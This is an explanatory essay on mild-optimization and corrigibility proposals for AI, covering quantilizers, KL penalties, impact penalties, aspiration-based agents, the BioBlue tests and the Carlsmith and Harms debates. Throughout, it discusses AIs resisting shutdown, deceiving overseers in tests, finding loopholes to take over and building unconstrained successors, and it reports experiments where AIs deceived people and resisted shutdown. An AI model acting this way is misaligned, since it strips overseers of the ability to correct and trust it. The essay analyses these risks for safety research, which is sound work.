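A quantilizer that chooses one step at a time can also build a very strange plan out of slightly strange steps. If a person would take each step of a five-step plan one time in a hundred, they would carry out the whole plan about once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of actions would carry it out every time if each step makes up that top 1% when its turn comes. The designers could have the quantilizer choose once among complete plans, which would limit the chance of this plan to one in a hundred million, but then it also gets only one chance to improve on what the person would do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of actions and gives an efficient way to compute the best policy, but it assumes that the harms of different actions are independent. A plan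 whose steps are harmless individually but harmful together violates that assumption.

Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines another weakness of the bound on costs. The bound holds only if whatever the utility function omits can only make things worse. Suppose instead that 99% of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the remaining 1% have a hidden cost of 99. These effects average to zero, so the person looks safe. But if the harmful 1% also score highest on the utility function, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes only harmful actions. Carey shows that when hidden effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. This seriously limits quantilization for an AI whose actions could affect the distant future, where even ordinary human actions can have large good or bad effects.

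Carey also tested the idea in three video games with misleading rewards. In one, the AI had to make a hopping robot travel, but the game rewarded leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. In another, it had to drive a car to a finish line, but the game rewarded being far to the right, so it parked on the right-hand hill. In the third, a pinball game, the AI could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better than the optimizer in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, even though pinball was the one game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Learning from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games introduces errors that the theorem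 doesn't cover.

The larger problem is that a quantilizer's safety limits its usefulness. If only one in a billion attempts by a human laboratory would find a working method for making the two identical strawberries, q has to be around one in a billion before the AI is likely to find one. The upper bound on the AI's risk is then a billion times the human risk, which is useful only if the human risk is extremely small. Quantilizers look much better for jobs that people already do reasonably well and would like done somewhat better.

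Developers would also need a trusted distribution and a way to train the AI to use it. According to a reply in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem. A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, suggests a simple approximation: draw N actions from the distribution and take the best. With N = 100, the chance of any particular action is at most 100 times its original probability, the same bound as for q = 0.01. Developers can easily do this with a language model's answers, but then they have to trust the model's typical answers instead of a careful person's.

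### Staying close to a base policy

Developers already use a related restraint when they train language models on human feedback. They start with a base model and train it to earn a high score from a reward model, but subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base:

objective = E[score] − β × KL(new model, base model)

The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. KL divergence measures the drift by averaging, over the new model's answers, the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. The penalty is therefore large if the model often gives an answer that was very rare before training, but fairly small if it gives that answer only occasionally.

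In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when such a penalty keeps a flawed score from doing harm. They write the score as true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no drift while being no more useful than the base model.

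Suppose the chance that an answer's score exceeds t is 1/t², so only one answer in a million scores above 1,000. If the model produces such answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 20 and the KL divergence is only 0.08. If it instead gives an answer that scores above a million once in every 100,000 replies, the average rises by the same amount but the divergence falls to 0.00015. A developer who read a few thousand of these replies would probably see nothing unusual. By contrast, if scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an increase of 20 would require a divergence of 200.

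Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works when the true value has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Under these conditions, weakening the penalty can raise the model's average true value without limit. They also study an agent that picks at random among all answers scoring above a threshold, which could describe a satisficer. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually makes the answers no better than average, because an extremely high score nearly always comes from an extremely large error.

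Whether a limit helps in this setting depends on where the developers put it. Capping the score of each answer prevents this kind of failure, because no single answer can earn an enormous score, but capping the credit for a high average score makes the failure more likely. Once the average earns nearly full credit, the model gains more by reducing its drift than by raising the average further. With heavy-tailed errors, it can keep its average high and its drift low by answering almost exactly as the base model does and very occasionally exploiting an extreme error. The model then looks restrained by every available measure, even though training has not made it more useful than the base model.

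In practice the errors may not be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, far too small a gain to justify the divergence. They couldn't search every possible text, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors.

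Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose a reward model scores terrible and excellent answers correctly but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. The errors average out to zero, but the highest scores still go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. The over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured may have a similar cause, since performance fell in their experiments even though reward models seem to have light tails. Catastrophic Goodhart only returns true value to the base model's level, so how bad it is depends on the base model.

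### Penalizing changes in what the AI can do

Another approach is to penalize the AI directly for gaining power. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced in 2020, the designers give the AI a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. These can be random. Before each action, the AI estimates how well it could achieve each of them if it took the action and how well if it did nothing. It then maximizes

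R(s, a) − (λ / scale) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here R is the reward for the real task in state s, Qᵢ is how well the AI could achieve auxiliary goal i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ if the AI does nothing. Money and computing power help with many random goals, so acquiring them changes many of the Qᵢ.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each with a Qᵢ of 10 if the AI does nothing, and λ is 1. Painting the car uses up a tin of paint and changes each Qᵢ by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.3/30 = 0.01. Taking over the neighbourhood to guard the garage raises each Qᵢ by 5, so the penalty is 15/30 = 0.5. With the earlier chances of success, painting with the brush now scores 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989, and guarding the garage scores 0.9999 − 0.5 = 0.4999. For a bounded goal, even a fairly crude penalty can outweigh the small gain from extra certainty. If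 the AI instead wanted as many pink cars as possible, the gain from taking over might exceed the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the method in five small grid worlds. The AI had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't leave, running over a bystander, disabling its off switch, undoing its own good work to cancel its impact, and interfering with somebody's dinner. The agent using the method got the best result in all five, while an ordinary reinforcement learner failed the first three. A version that penalized only losses of ability still disabled the off switch, because staying on increases what an agent can do. Later in 2020, Turner and other colleagues used a single random auxiliary goal in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The AI completed its tasks with fewer side effects,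 but with a modest drop in performance.

All of these worlds contained one agent that couldn't build another. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a more capable AI could create a second agent to do its work. The second agent could grow very powerful while keeping the first agent's abilities where they would have been if the first had done nothing, perhaps by obstructing it. The penalty would then be close to zero even though the two agents together controlled a great deal. The penalty also depends on what "doing nothing" leads to, which is hard to define for an AI halfway through a job that would be dangerous to abandon.

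If both problems were solved, this approach would probably be the best one for a narrow task. It is poorly suited to a modest utopia, because an AI that looks after everybody has to make large changes and keep the power to make more. A penalty strict enough to prevent a takeover would probably also prevent the AI from looking after everybody.

### Aiming for an amount instead of a maximum

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues want to do without maximization altogether. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* questions whether any objective function could make a very capable maximizer behave morally, and *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* recommends much more research on alternatives. In the simplest version of their approach, the AI receives an aspiration, such as an expected 100 paperclips, and tries to meet it without exceeding it. If a small plan would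 produce 80 on average and a large one 140, it can choose the large plan with probability 1/3:

(2/3) × 80 + (1/3) × 140 = 100

After each step, the AI sets a new aspiration for the situation it has reached, so that the overall average still matches the original aspiration. If that aspiration is achievable and the AI's model of the world is accurate, the expected result is exactly what people asked for.

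Asking an AI to make 100 paperclips on average removes one reason that maximizers with bounded goals seek power. The AI gains nothing by becoming 99.999% sure of its result, so it doesn't need to build a second factory or recount its paperclips endlessly. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 paperclips meets the same aspiration, and so does taking over the world and then making 100 paperclips. Heitzig and colleagues would add safety criteria to choose among the ways of meeting an aspiration, such as preferring predictable results and small changes to the world. Specifying those criteria well is much the same problem as specifying an impact penalty. However, the AI has no competing drive to get more out of the task, so it has less reason to exploit flaws in a rough criterion.

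### Do language models keep to a limit?

The obvious way to impose a limit on a language model is to state it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well this works over long runs. It put Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, through four simple text simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the model saw the full history and a separate reward for each objective, then replied with one or two numbers.

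In the easiest simulation, each model had to keep one quantity near a target despite random changes, much as a body regulates its temperature. Both models mostly succeeded. With two independent quantities, both models sometimes did well at first and then drove one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept increasing the second until it was more than 230 too high. In another run, each time it added five more units than the time before, and it ended almost 11,000 above the target. Near the end it added 325 units in one step, which earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of about 110,000.

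A third simulation gave diminishing returns on two goods and explicitly penalized imbalance between them. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its ten units per step fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the first good. By the end it had 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. Under the simulation's formula, ten more units of the second good would then have earned over six times as much as the last ten units of the first. A hint that balance was necessary improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures.

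In the last simulation, the models harvested a renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini often took too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini settled into a cycle of taking two, three and four units, although it could have taken five every time without reducing the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimization, but a real maximizer wouldn't have given up 110,000 points to gain 325. They suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent answers, and a dose that grows by five each time looks very much like that kind of repetition. They also consider that a model may fall back on "more is better" when it loses track. They didn't report overall scores, so it isn't clear how common the failures were, and both models are far behind current ones. The experiment is still a useful warning, because the models seemed to understand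 the limits, and a 30-step test would have missed some of the worst runs. They plan a harder version with goods that are useful only together, like left and right shoes.

### Would a lazy AI stay lazy?

Even if developers produced an AI that reliably stopped at "good enough", it might build another AI that didn't. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a very lazy person who has the chance to create a hard-working servant to do everything for them from then on. A lazier person would find the servant more attractive. Even an AI that doesn't mind work might find building a harder-working AI about as easy as doing the job itself, and aiming for "good enough" gives it no reason to object. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI also wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if that took little enough effort.

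Armstrong made a more formal version of the argument in 2011. An agent that maximizes a utility function will, on average, achieve at least as much utility as one that satisfices. So becoming a maximizer is a simple way for a satisficer to reach its threshold, since rewriting one line of its code may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

A commenter on his post gave an example in which a satisficer has to change to reach its target. Sally will settle for an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5, less than the nine she needs. If she turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the nine and take ten, which raises her expectation to nine. Sally could avoid changing herself by choosing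 her whole strategy in advance and sticking to it, but here that strategy is the same as a maximizer's.

Most situations are less awkward than Sally's. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to rewrite itself, but no reason not to either. The argument therefore shows only that satisficing gives no protection against building a maximizer, not that every satisficer wants to build one. The danger depends on how often building one is the easiest acceptable plan, which may be rare for an AI painting a car and more common for one trying to cure cancer.

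MIRI points out that handing a job to a maximizer is often a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the trusted person whose behaviour a quantilizer copies would almost never do this, the usual bound limits how likely the quantilizer is to do it. This protection is weaker if the designers copy AI researchers, whose work includes building stronger optimizers. An aspiration-based agent that aims for 100 paperclips also has some protection, because a maximizer would make far too many. But it could still build another agent that optimizes extremely hard for making exactly 100.

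Designers could also count a successor's efforts as the AI's own, so that, as Arbital suggests, building a second AI counts as mild only if the second AI is equally mild. It is hard to define which systems this rule should cover, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, and nearly all useful software searches for the best option by some measure. The rule would have to permit a route planner but forbid a superintelligence and anything in between that might become one.

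A lazy AI might also hesitate to build a cleverer AI as its servant, because the servant might not do what its maker wants. If the lazy AI understands how hard this alignment problem is, painting the car itself could well be less trouble. This protection disappears once the AI knows how to copy its goals reliably into another AI, or can make itself more diligent without changing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the servant example simplifies a deeper reason. They think "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than "push a little, but not too hard, and don't build anything that pushes harder", so they expect a growing AI to end up planning the simpler way. They also note that laziness limits an AI less as its abilities grow, because the same small effort achieves more. Someone who claims to have no great ambitions might still wipe out malaria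 if a reliable genie made it easy. The point about laziness is hard to dispute, but the claim about simplicity is a judgement about minds that nobody has built. A limit can also be simple to state, as the rule for a quantilizer is. It may still be hard to train into an AI, though, and AI companies have little incentive to try, since customers pay for agents that keep working until the job is done.

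## Following instructions instead of pursuing a utopia

A satisficer or a quantilizer still has a goal for the world but pursues it less aggressively. A more radical response to value fragility is to build an AI that has no goal of its own for the world and follows its operators' instructions instead.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats this as one of two fundamentally different approaches to alignment. Builders can try to make a CEV-style sovereign, whose goals are so good that nobody needs to stop it, or a corrigible AI, whose goals are imperfect but which still doesn't take over. He warns that mixing up the two can confuse people about whether alignment has to be difficult. Someone could argue that an AI doesn't need an off switch because its values are perfect, then change approaches mid-argument and say its values don't need to be perfect because it has a reliable off switch, which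 makes both problems seem to disappear.

Yudkowsky thinks that both approaches would fail. He says human values are too strange and complicated to teach an AI on the first try, even if nobody has to write them down by hand. He considers corrigibility less hopeless, but expects it to conflict with the reasoning that makes an AI capable. He compares it to training a system that has worked out the general rules of arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might produce that answer on familiar problems, but it would probably break on new ones. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down.

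The comparison works only if resisting shutdown is as much a part of general intelligence as correct addition is of arithmetic. That is plausible for an AI that judges every plan only by its results, because being switched off nearly always interferes with getting the results it wants. It is less obvious for an AI that also cares about the actions it takes to get them.

### Rules about actions instead of goals for outcomes

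Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that value is fragile if an AI optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals. He also thinks it quite plausible that current training methods produce AIs with strange, inhuman motives. He concludes that nobody should use current methods to build a sovereign, and that developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions without going rogue. In his usage, going rogue includes resisting shutdown, resisting changes to their values and taking over the world. Carlsmith was about to start a job at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and says he was speaking only for himself.

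An AI's motives for rejecting such actions then matter more than its vision of the future. Philosophers call a motive consequentialist if it is based on an action's results, and non-consequentialist if it is based on the action itself. Someone with a strict rule against lying, for example, won't make a statement if it would be a lie. They may refuse to lie today even though they know that refusing will lead them to tell five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number they tell.

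Carlsmith wants AIs to relate to instructions in the same way. Suppose an AI expects to carry out a thousand more instructions if it stays on, and its operator tells it to shut down. If its goal were to follow as many instructions as possible, it would disobey this one so it could follow the rest. If it checks only whether its next action follows its instructions, it shuts down.

An AI that follows instructions can still work towards distant results when someone asks it to. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who goes to great lengths to save children's lives because virtue requires it. The AI pursues the result only to follow the instruction, so it has no reason to continue once the instruction changes.

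The AI also only needs to behave well on the tasks people give it, with the abilities and opportunities it actually has, not in every imaginable situation. Developers can therefore limit its opportunities as well as shape its motives, for example by keeping it away from systems it could use to escape. In the terms of Carlsmith's analysis of takeover, they can try to reduce the AI's ambition and make sure its satisfaction, inhibition and aversion to failure outweigh whatever ambition remains.

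### Recognizing a cat and making the most cat-like image

Carlsmith suspects that rules about actions tolerate more error than goals do, and he illustrates this with image classifiers. Classifiers don't identify cats quite as people do, and researchers can construct adversarial examples, images that a classifier mislabels but a person wouldn't. Classifiers are still reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike the ones they trained on. But producing the most cat-like image possible means searching for whatever the classifier scores highest, and that search may well find images the classifier gets wrong.

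Suppose a program classifies a million pictures, half of which show cats. It gets all of them right except for ten strange patterns, which it scores as more cat-like than any picture of a cat. Someone who picks at random from the pictures it labels as cats has about a one in 50,000 chance of getting a pattern, but someone who picks the highest-scoring picture will always get one.

Carlsmith thinks that choosing an action compatible with a common-sense reading of the instructions is more like picking out a cat than like making the ultimate cat. Similarly, an honest person checks that a planned action is honest enough and then decides on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. He admits that his picture of maximization is a bit unclear. When he asked current AI systems for a maximally cat-like image, the results were quite reasonable. A harsher test would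 use a classifier's internal workings to search for the input it scores highest. He leans towards this harsher test because people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either.

He makes the same point with two AIs. One has an aversion to dishonesty that keeps it from going rogue. The other cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that leads to the same behaviour in training but differs from honesty elsewhere. The second AI will sometimes do odd things, but it won't necessarily do anything catastrophic, since schmonesty may also agree with honesty in the unusual cases that matter. Human ideas of honesty vary too. Bob and Sally might disagree about some far-fetched hypothetical cases but agree about nearly everything that comes up in ordinary life. If you trust Sally in some unusual situation, their disagreement is a reason to be less sure about Bob, but hardly a reason to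 expect him to lie.

Even an AI that looked for the most schmonest action possible might be fairly safe. The most schmonest thing to say could be quite different from the most honest one, but neither is likely to involve conquering the world. A long-term goal is more dangerous because power helps with almost any such goal, good or bad.

This is a strong reply to the claim that an AI's motives have to be exactly right, but a weaker guide to how wrong they can be. Carlsmith notes that people have argued that value is fragile, but he hasn't seen a similar argument that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that a slight change in an AI's rules would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power even if its behaviour in training stayed the same. The lack of such an argument doesn't show that corrigibility is robust, though. His example also begins with an AI whose honesty already keeps it safe,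 and Yudkowsky thinks nobody can build that.

### Ways around a rule

The cat comparison works best if the AI picks more or less arbitrarily from the actions its rules allow. An AI with a demanding task will pick the most effective one. If its rules mistakenly permit ten plans out of a million, and those ten are takeover plans that would do the job better than any legitimate plan, it will choose one of them, just as the search for the highest score always found a pattern.

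An AI that won't lie may look for a takeover plan that doesn't count as lying, and forbidding more actions only makes it look elsewhere. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and Carlsmith regards it as one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigibility. Human-like morals wouldn't obviously help either, since even an AI with ideal scruples could probably find a plan they allowed if it had enough plans to choose from.

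He mainly replies that developers should keep an AI from having so many routes. This is much more realistic for AIs of intermediate ability than for a superintelligence, and he mostly wants to make the intermediate ones safe. He is also fairly optimistic about writing the instructions. In an earlier essay in the series, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he argues that sabotage, escape, harming people and trying to take over all flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions, so the list of forbidden acts doesn't have to settle many subtle cases. Developers might even be able to tell an AI to behave "corrigibly" and rely on it to understand the word. Other obedient AIs could help look for loopholes.

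Some loopholes appear only when the AI changes or builds another AI. An AI might learn what a lie is and then come to understand the world so differently that its old concept of lying no longer clearly applies to anything. An AI that won't lie might also build another that will. Carlsmith thinks a good enough solution to corrigibility would cover this case, since building a disobedient successor is one way of going rogue.

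A different approach makes an AI defer to people because it is unsure what they really want. The AI then has a reason to resolve its uncertainty, perhaps by scanning its operator's brain against her wishes, and once it is sure, it no longer has a reason to defer.

### How much weight a prohibition should have

An AI that dislikes lying might still lie if that would help it take over the world. An absolute prohibition on lying could prevent this, but *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* lists several problems with it. People might want an AI to lie if the stakes were high enough. An AI with two absolute prohibitions may face a situation where every option breaks one of them, unless it can always comply by doing nothing. And an AI that puts avoiding lies before everything else may become so obsessed with tiny risks that it prefers to say nothing at all, since almost any sentence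 has some chance of being false.

Carlsmith concludes that prohibitions should have a finite weight, heavy enough to stop an AI from seeking power but light enough to leave it useful. There may not always be such a weight. Suppose an ordinary job is worth 10 to the AI and carries a 1% chance of an action that counts as a lie, while a takeover is worth 1,000 and requires one certain lie. If a lie costs the AI w, then

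it does the job only if 10 > 0.01 × w, so w has to be below 1,000

it rejects the takeover only if w > 1,000

No value of w gives both results. If the takeover were worth only 500, any weight between 500 and 1,000 would give both. A rule about actions therefore works better in an AI that places little value on power, and the bounded goals and risk aversion described earlier could make the rule's weight easier to set. Developers could also train the AI to judge more accurately what counts as a lie, which would reduce the 1% and allow a larger weight.

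### Tasks that last for years

An AI that only answered questions for a few minutes at a time would have little use for power. But people also want AIs that can run a business or a research programme, and an AI told to "make me lots of money over the next ten years" would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Carlsmith takes this argument for expecting AIs to have long-term goals more seriously than the others.

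He replies that a goal extending over years is much more limited than one covering all future galaxies, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI with a goal that broad. He adds that AIs that care only about the near future could still do a great deal of useful work, including watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour and helping with alignment research. He also argues that an obedient AI would have a long-term goal only when someone gave it one, and that different copies of it would have different instructions.

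These replies reduce the number of AIs with a reason to seek power, but they don't remove the problem, because he concedes that at least some AIs will need to be ambitious to some degree. Ten years is also long enough for an AI to gain power and benefit from it. An AI working as a company's chief strategist has a use for influence that takes years to build, unlike the AI that wanted a red car by noon on Friday. For AIs like the strategist, safety depends on limits to what they can do and on the strength of their inhibitions.

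### Is obedience unnatural for an advanced mind?

Yudkowsky's arithmetic comparison suggests that a capable mind will tend to drop any rule that gets in the way of its goals. One argument for this uses money pumps. Somebody who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each trade and end up with the fruit they started with. The argument is that a powerful AI presumably won't let this happen, so it will act as though it maximizes a single consistent utility function. An agent with a rule against lying doesn't fit that description well, because it won't tell one lie now to avoid five later.

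Carlsmith is very sceptical of this argument. An agent can have perfectly consistent preferences each time it chooses, and still care on Monday about not lying on Monday and on Tuesday about not lying on Tuesday. Time isn't part of the theorems, so it isn't clear why they would rule this out. Even if a trader could in theory take money from such an agent, the losses might be too small to matter. Traits like energy and charm help people succeed more than being immune to money pumps does. He suspects that researchers have made corrigibility look harder than it is by trying to derive it from agents that maximize a fixed utility function. If he is right, MIRI's failure to find a formula shows that this kind of agent is hard to make corrigible, but not that other kinds are.

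Carlsmith thinks a more practical form of the objection is better. An AI that can't break the law will usually make less money than one that can, at least where lawbreaking would go unpunished. So the AI's drive to make money always works against its obedience to the law, and this pressure grows with the AI's power. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have solved this. He adds that superintelligent minds may have a strong tendency to act independently, and that there are ethical questions about creating a being whose motives restrain it as chains and cages restrain a prisoner.

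### From safe tests to real opportunities

All of this assumes that developers can get good behaviour to carry over from situations where an AI can't do much harm to situations where it can. Carlsmith divides the work into four steps. Developers have to get the AI to follow instructions where going rogue isn't a real option, make sure it isn't just pretending, learn enough about how its behaviour generalizes to be confident about how it will act in dangerous situations, and give it instructions that forbid going rogue in those situations.

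The comparison with cat pictures is weakest when it comes to deception. An image classifier isn't trying to mislead anyone about how it will handle the next picture, but an AI that wanted power might behave perfectly in every test to hide its aims. Carlsmith says he is very worried about this, and many of his more hopeful remarks about generalization are about AIs that aren't deceiving anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would have more options. Carlsmith considers that possible but not inevitable. Developers could increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it again at its new level before giving it important work. The step from safe to dangerous situations might then be fairly small. A company would need a lot of patience to do this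 with every improvement. Some opportunities to go rogue are also hard to fake, because a clever AI may be able to tell the difference.

He also thinks people should learn from good behaviour as well as bad. If an AI that threatens its users is evidence that alignment is difficult, the many AIs that don't are evidence against this. When he wrote in November 2025, AIs had deceived people and resisted shutdown in experiments, but mostly for reasons humans could recognize, such as completing a task or trying to be helpful or harmless. He hadn't seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

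Carlsmith hopes that more advanced AIs will follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of that time. Some copies might go rogue on strange inputs, but the vast majority could help deal with them. Whether this is reliable enough depends on how often failures happen and whether they are related. If one run in 10,000 went badly wrong, a company with a million runs a day would have a hundred failures a day. That might be manageable if the failures were unrelated and each did little damage. It would be much worse if the same situation made many copies fail together, because the copies meant to contain the failures would be failing too. Carlsmith says that relying on strange, poorly understood motives to keep a superintelligent AI obedient would be extremely dangerous. He wants to use moderately capable AIs to find a better method before anyone has to do that.

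### Corrigibility as the only goal

Carlsmith's AI would have rules that limit how it carries out its tasks. In *0. CAST*, the overview of a series of essays, Max Harms (2024) proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Harms is a researcher at MIRI, but the proposal is his own. He used to regard corrigibility as a mix of properties that sounded nice but were hard to achieve, perhaps because they were incompatible with being an agent. He now thinks obedience, caution, openness, low impact and willingness to be shut down all follow from one fairly simple idea. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes corrigibility as an overriding objective of empowering particular people to guide, correct and control the AI.

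He wants corrigibility to be the AI's only goal because any other final goal gives the AI a reason to resist correction. For example, an AI with the final goals of being corrigible and curing cancer has a reason to stop its operators from weakening the cancer goal. An AI whose only goal is corrigibility can still work on a cure if its operators ask it to, since that work is then part of serving them.

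Harms also hoped that a near miss would be recoverable. An almost corrigible AI would tend to help people find and repair its remaining flaws, so each version could be better than the last. He pictured a basin, with perfect corrigibility at the bottom and nearby AIs rolling towards it. An AI with nearly correct human values would have no such tendency, because it would want to keep the values it had. Being able to recover from a near miss would be a major advantage over CEV, though Harms always acknowledged that an opposing pressure might win and make almost corrigible AIs less corrigible over time.

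He has since found serious flaws in the proposal. The worst was in his mathematical definition of the human power that the AI is supposed to increase, which he says "failed catastrophically". In a simplified form, it was

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values chosen at random, and f(x, y) is the world the AI brings about if a person has values x and gives an instruction expressing values y. The first term rewards the AI for following instructions. The second was meant as a baseline, the result if the instruction had expressed some other values.

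Suppose that following an instruction produces a world worth 1 by the values the instruction expresses and 0 by any others, and that a ruined world is worth −100 by everyone's values. When v and v′ differ, an obedient AI scores 1 − 0 = 1. An AI that obeys when an instruction doesn't match the person's real values, and ruins the world otherwise, scores 1 − (−100) = 101. When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel and both AIs score 0. The second AI therefore scores much higher overall, but it would ruin the real world, because people's instructions usually do match their values.

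Harms found this mistake himself, more than a year after publishing the definition. One bad formula doesn't refute the underlying idea, but it does illustrate Carlsmith's contrast. Once corrigibility becomes a quantity to maximize, it has the same weakness as any other proxy, and a small error in the formula can be as bad as a small error in a description of human values.

The picture of a basin was also misleading, because two AIs can be almost equally corrigible but work very differently, so the last improvement might require an entirely new design. Developers also need to notice what remains wrong. An engineer who stops an engine from making a worrying noise can run it to see whether the fault has gone, but people can't safely test whether an AI is corrigible by giving it a chance to take over. Harms now thinks that without a much better theory of how minds work, developers would stop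 seeing signs of trouble long before they had fixed the underlying problems.

Even so, he prefers corrigibility to the other targets if people insist on building such an AI, though he would rather they stopped. His proposal remains almost entirely untested. When Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, there were no benchmarks for it, and nobody had tested it in a training run or a paper.

### What developers are aiming for

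Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) makes a similar but less demanding proposal. The central goal of the first AGIs would be to do what their users mean, and to check with them when necessary. If a user told such an AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it could ask whether she objected to experiments on people. Nobody would have to describe human values precisely and permanently in advance, because users could correct the AI as it went along. Herd also hopes that people could treat the AI as a collaborator in keeping it aligned as it grows more capable, which depends on its answering honestly about its own flaws.

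A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd was more confident that developers would try this, though he had become less sure it would be easy. He wrote that instruction-following was already the main target in practice and would likely remain so until the first real AGIs. He therefore wanted researchers to find out how it could fail before anyone relied on it.

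Harms describes the same companies rather differently, as training for a vague notion of ethical assistance or for a mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. He thinks they don't understand corrigibility deeply. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal*, which restates his argument for a wider audience, warns that AI companies are on course to give superhuman AIs goals that conflict with corrigibility. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model can follow most of its users' instructions and also refuse a request that would hurt someone, and companies plainly want both.

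Whether the mixture is dangerous depends on what the model does after refusing. Its developers lose very little control if it declines to help but still lets them retrain it. But if it deceives them to stay harmless, its good values have made it incorrigible. Carlsmith observes that AIs have sometimes misbehaved in order to be helpful or harmless, which suggests that Harms's worry is realistic even when people approve of the values involved.

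An AI with no values except obedience will obey whoever controls it. Harms calls corrigible AI "extremely vulnerable to misuse" and says that a superintelligent one should answer only to wise representatives, though he has no reliable way to find them. One sympathetic reviewer of his essays worries that corrigible AI would concentrate power too much. If there are many powerful AIs and alignment turns out not to be too hard, the reviewer can imagine the constitutional approach, in which developers train a model on a written statement of values, leading to a better world. An AI trained this way could refuse to help a tyrant. To be safe as well, it would have to not resist when its legitimate operators wanted to change its values, and be able to tell those operators from a tyrant.

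## What settling for less would cost, and whether it could be temporary

An AI that follows instructions lets people decide what kind of future to ask for, and they might well ask for something comfortable. Developers who aim an AI at a modest utopia make that choice in advance. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider how much value a future could lose even if everyone in it were safe, rich and content.

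They measure value with gambles. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. The best feasible future is about as good as one that turns out better than 99.99% of the ways history might go. A future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5 and near-best if more than 0.9. A low value means that a better future would be worth a large risk of extinction, not that anyone has a bad life.

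### What a pleasant future might get wrong

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia", which they think is probably not close to the best possible future. In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose would probably consider this about as good as a future could be.

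One possible mistake is the size of the population. If every happy life adds to the value of the world, this society misses nearly all the value a settled galaxy could contain, even though nobody living in it has reason to complain. But filling the galaxy could also be a mistake. Critical-level views count only well-being above some threshold and subtract any shortfall, so a vast number of happy but very short-lived minds could be worse than none.

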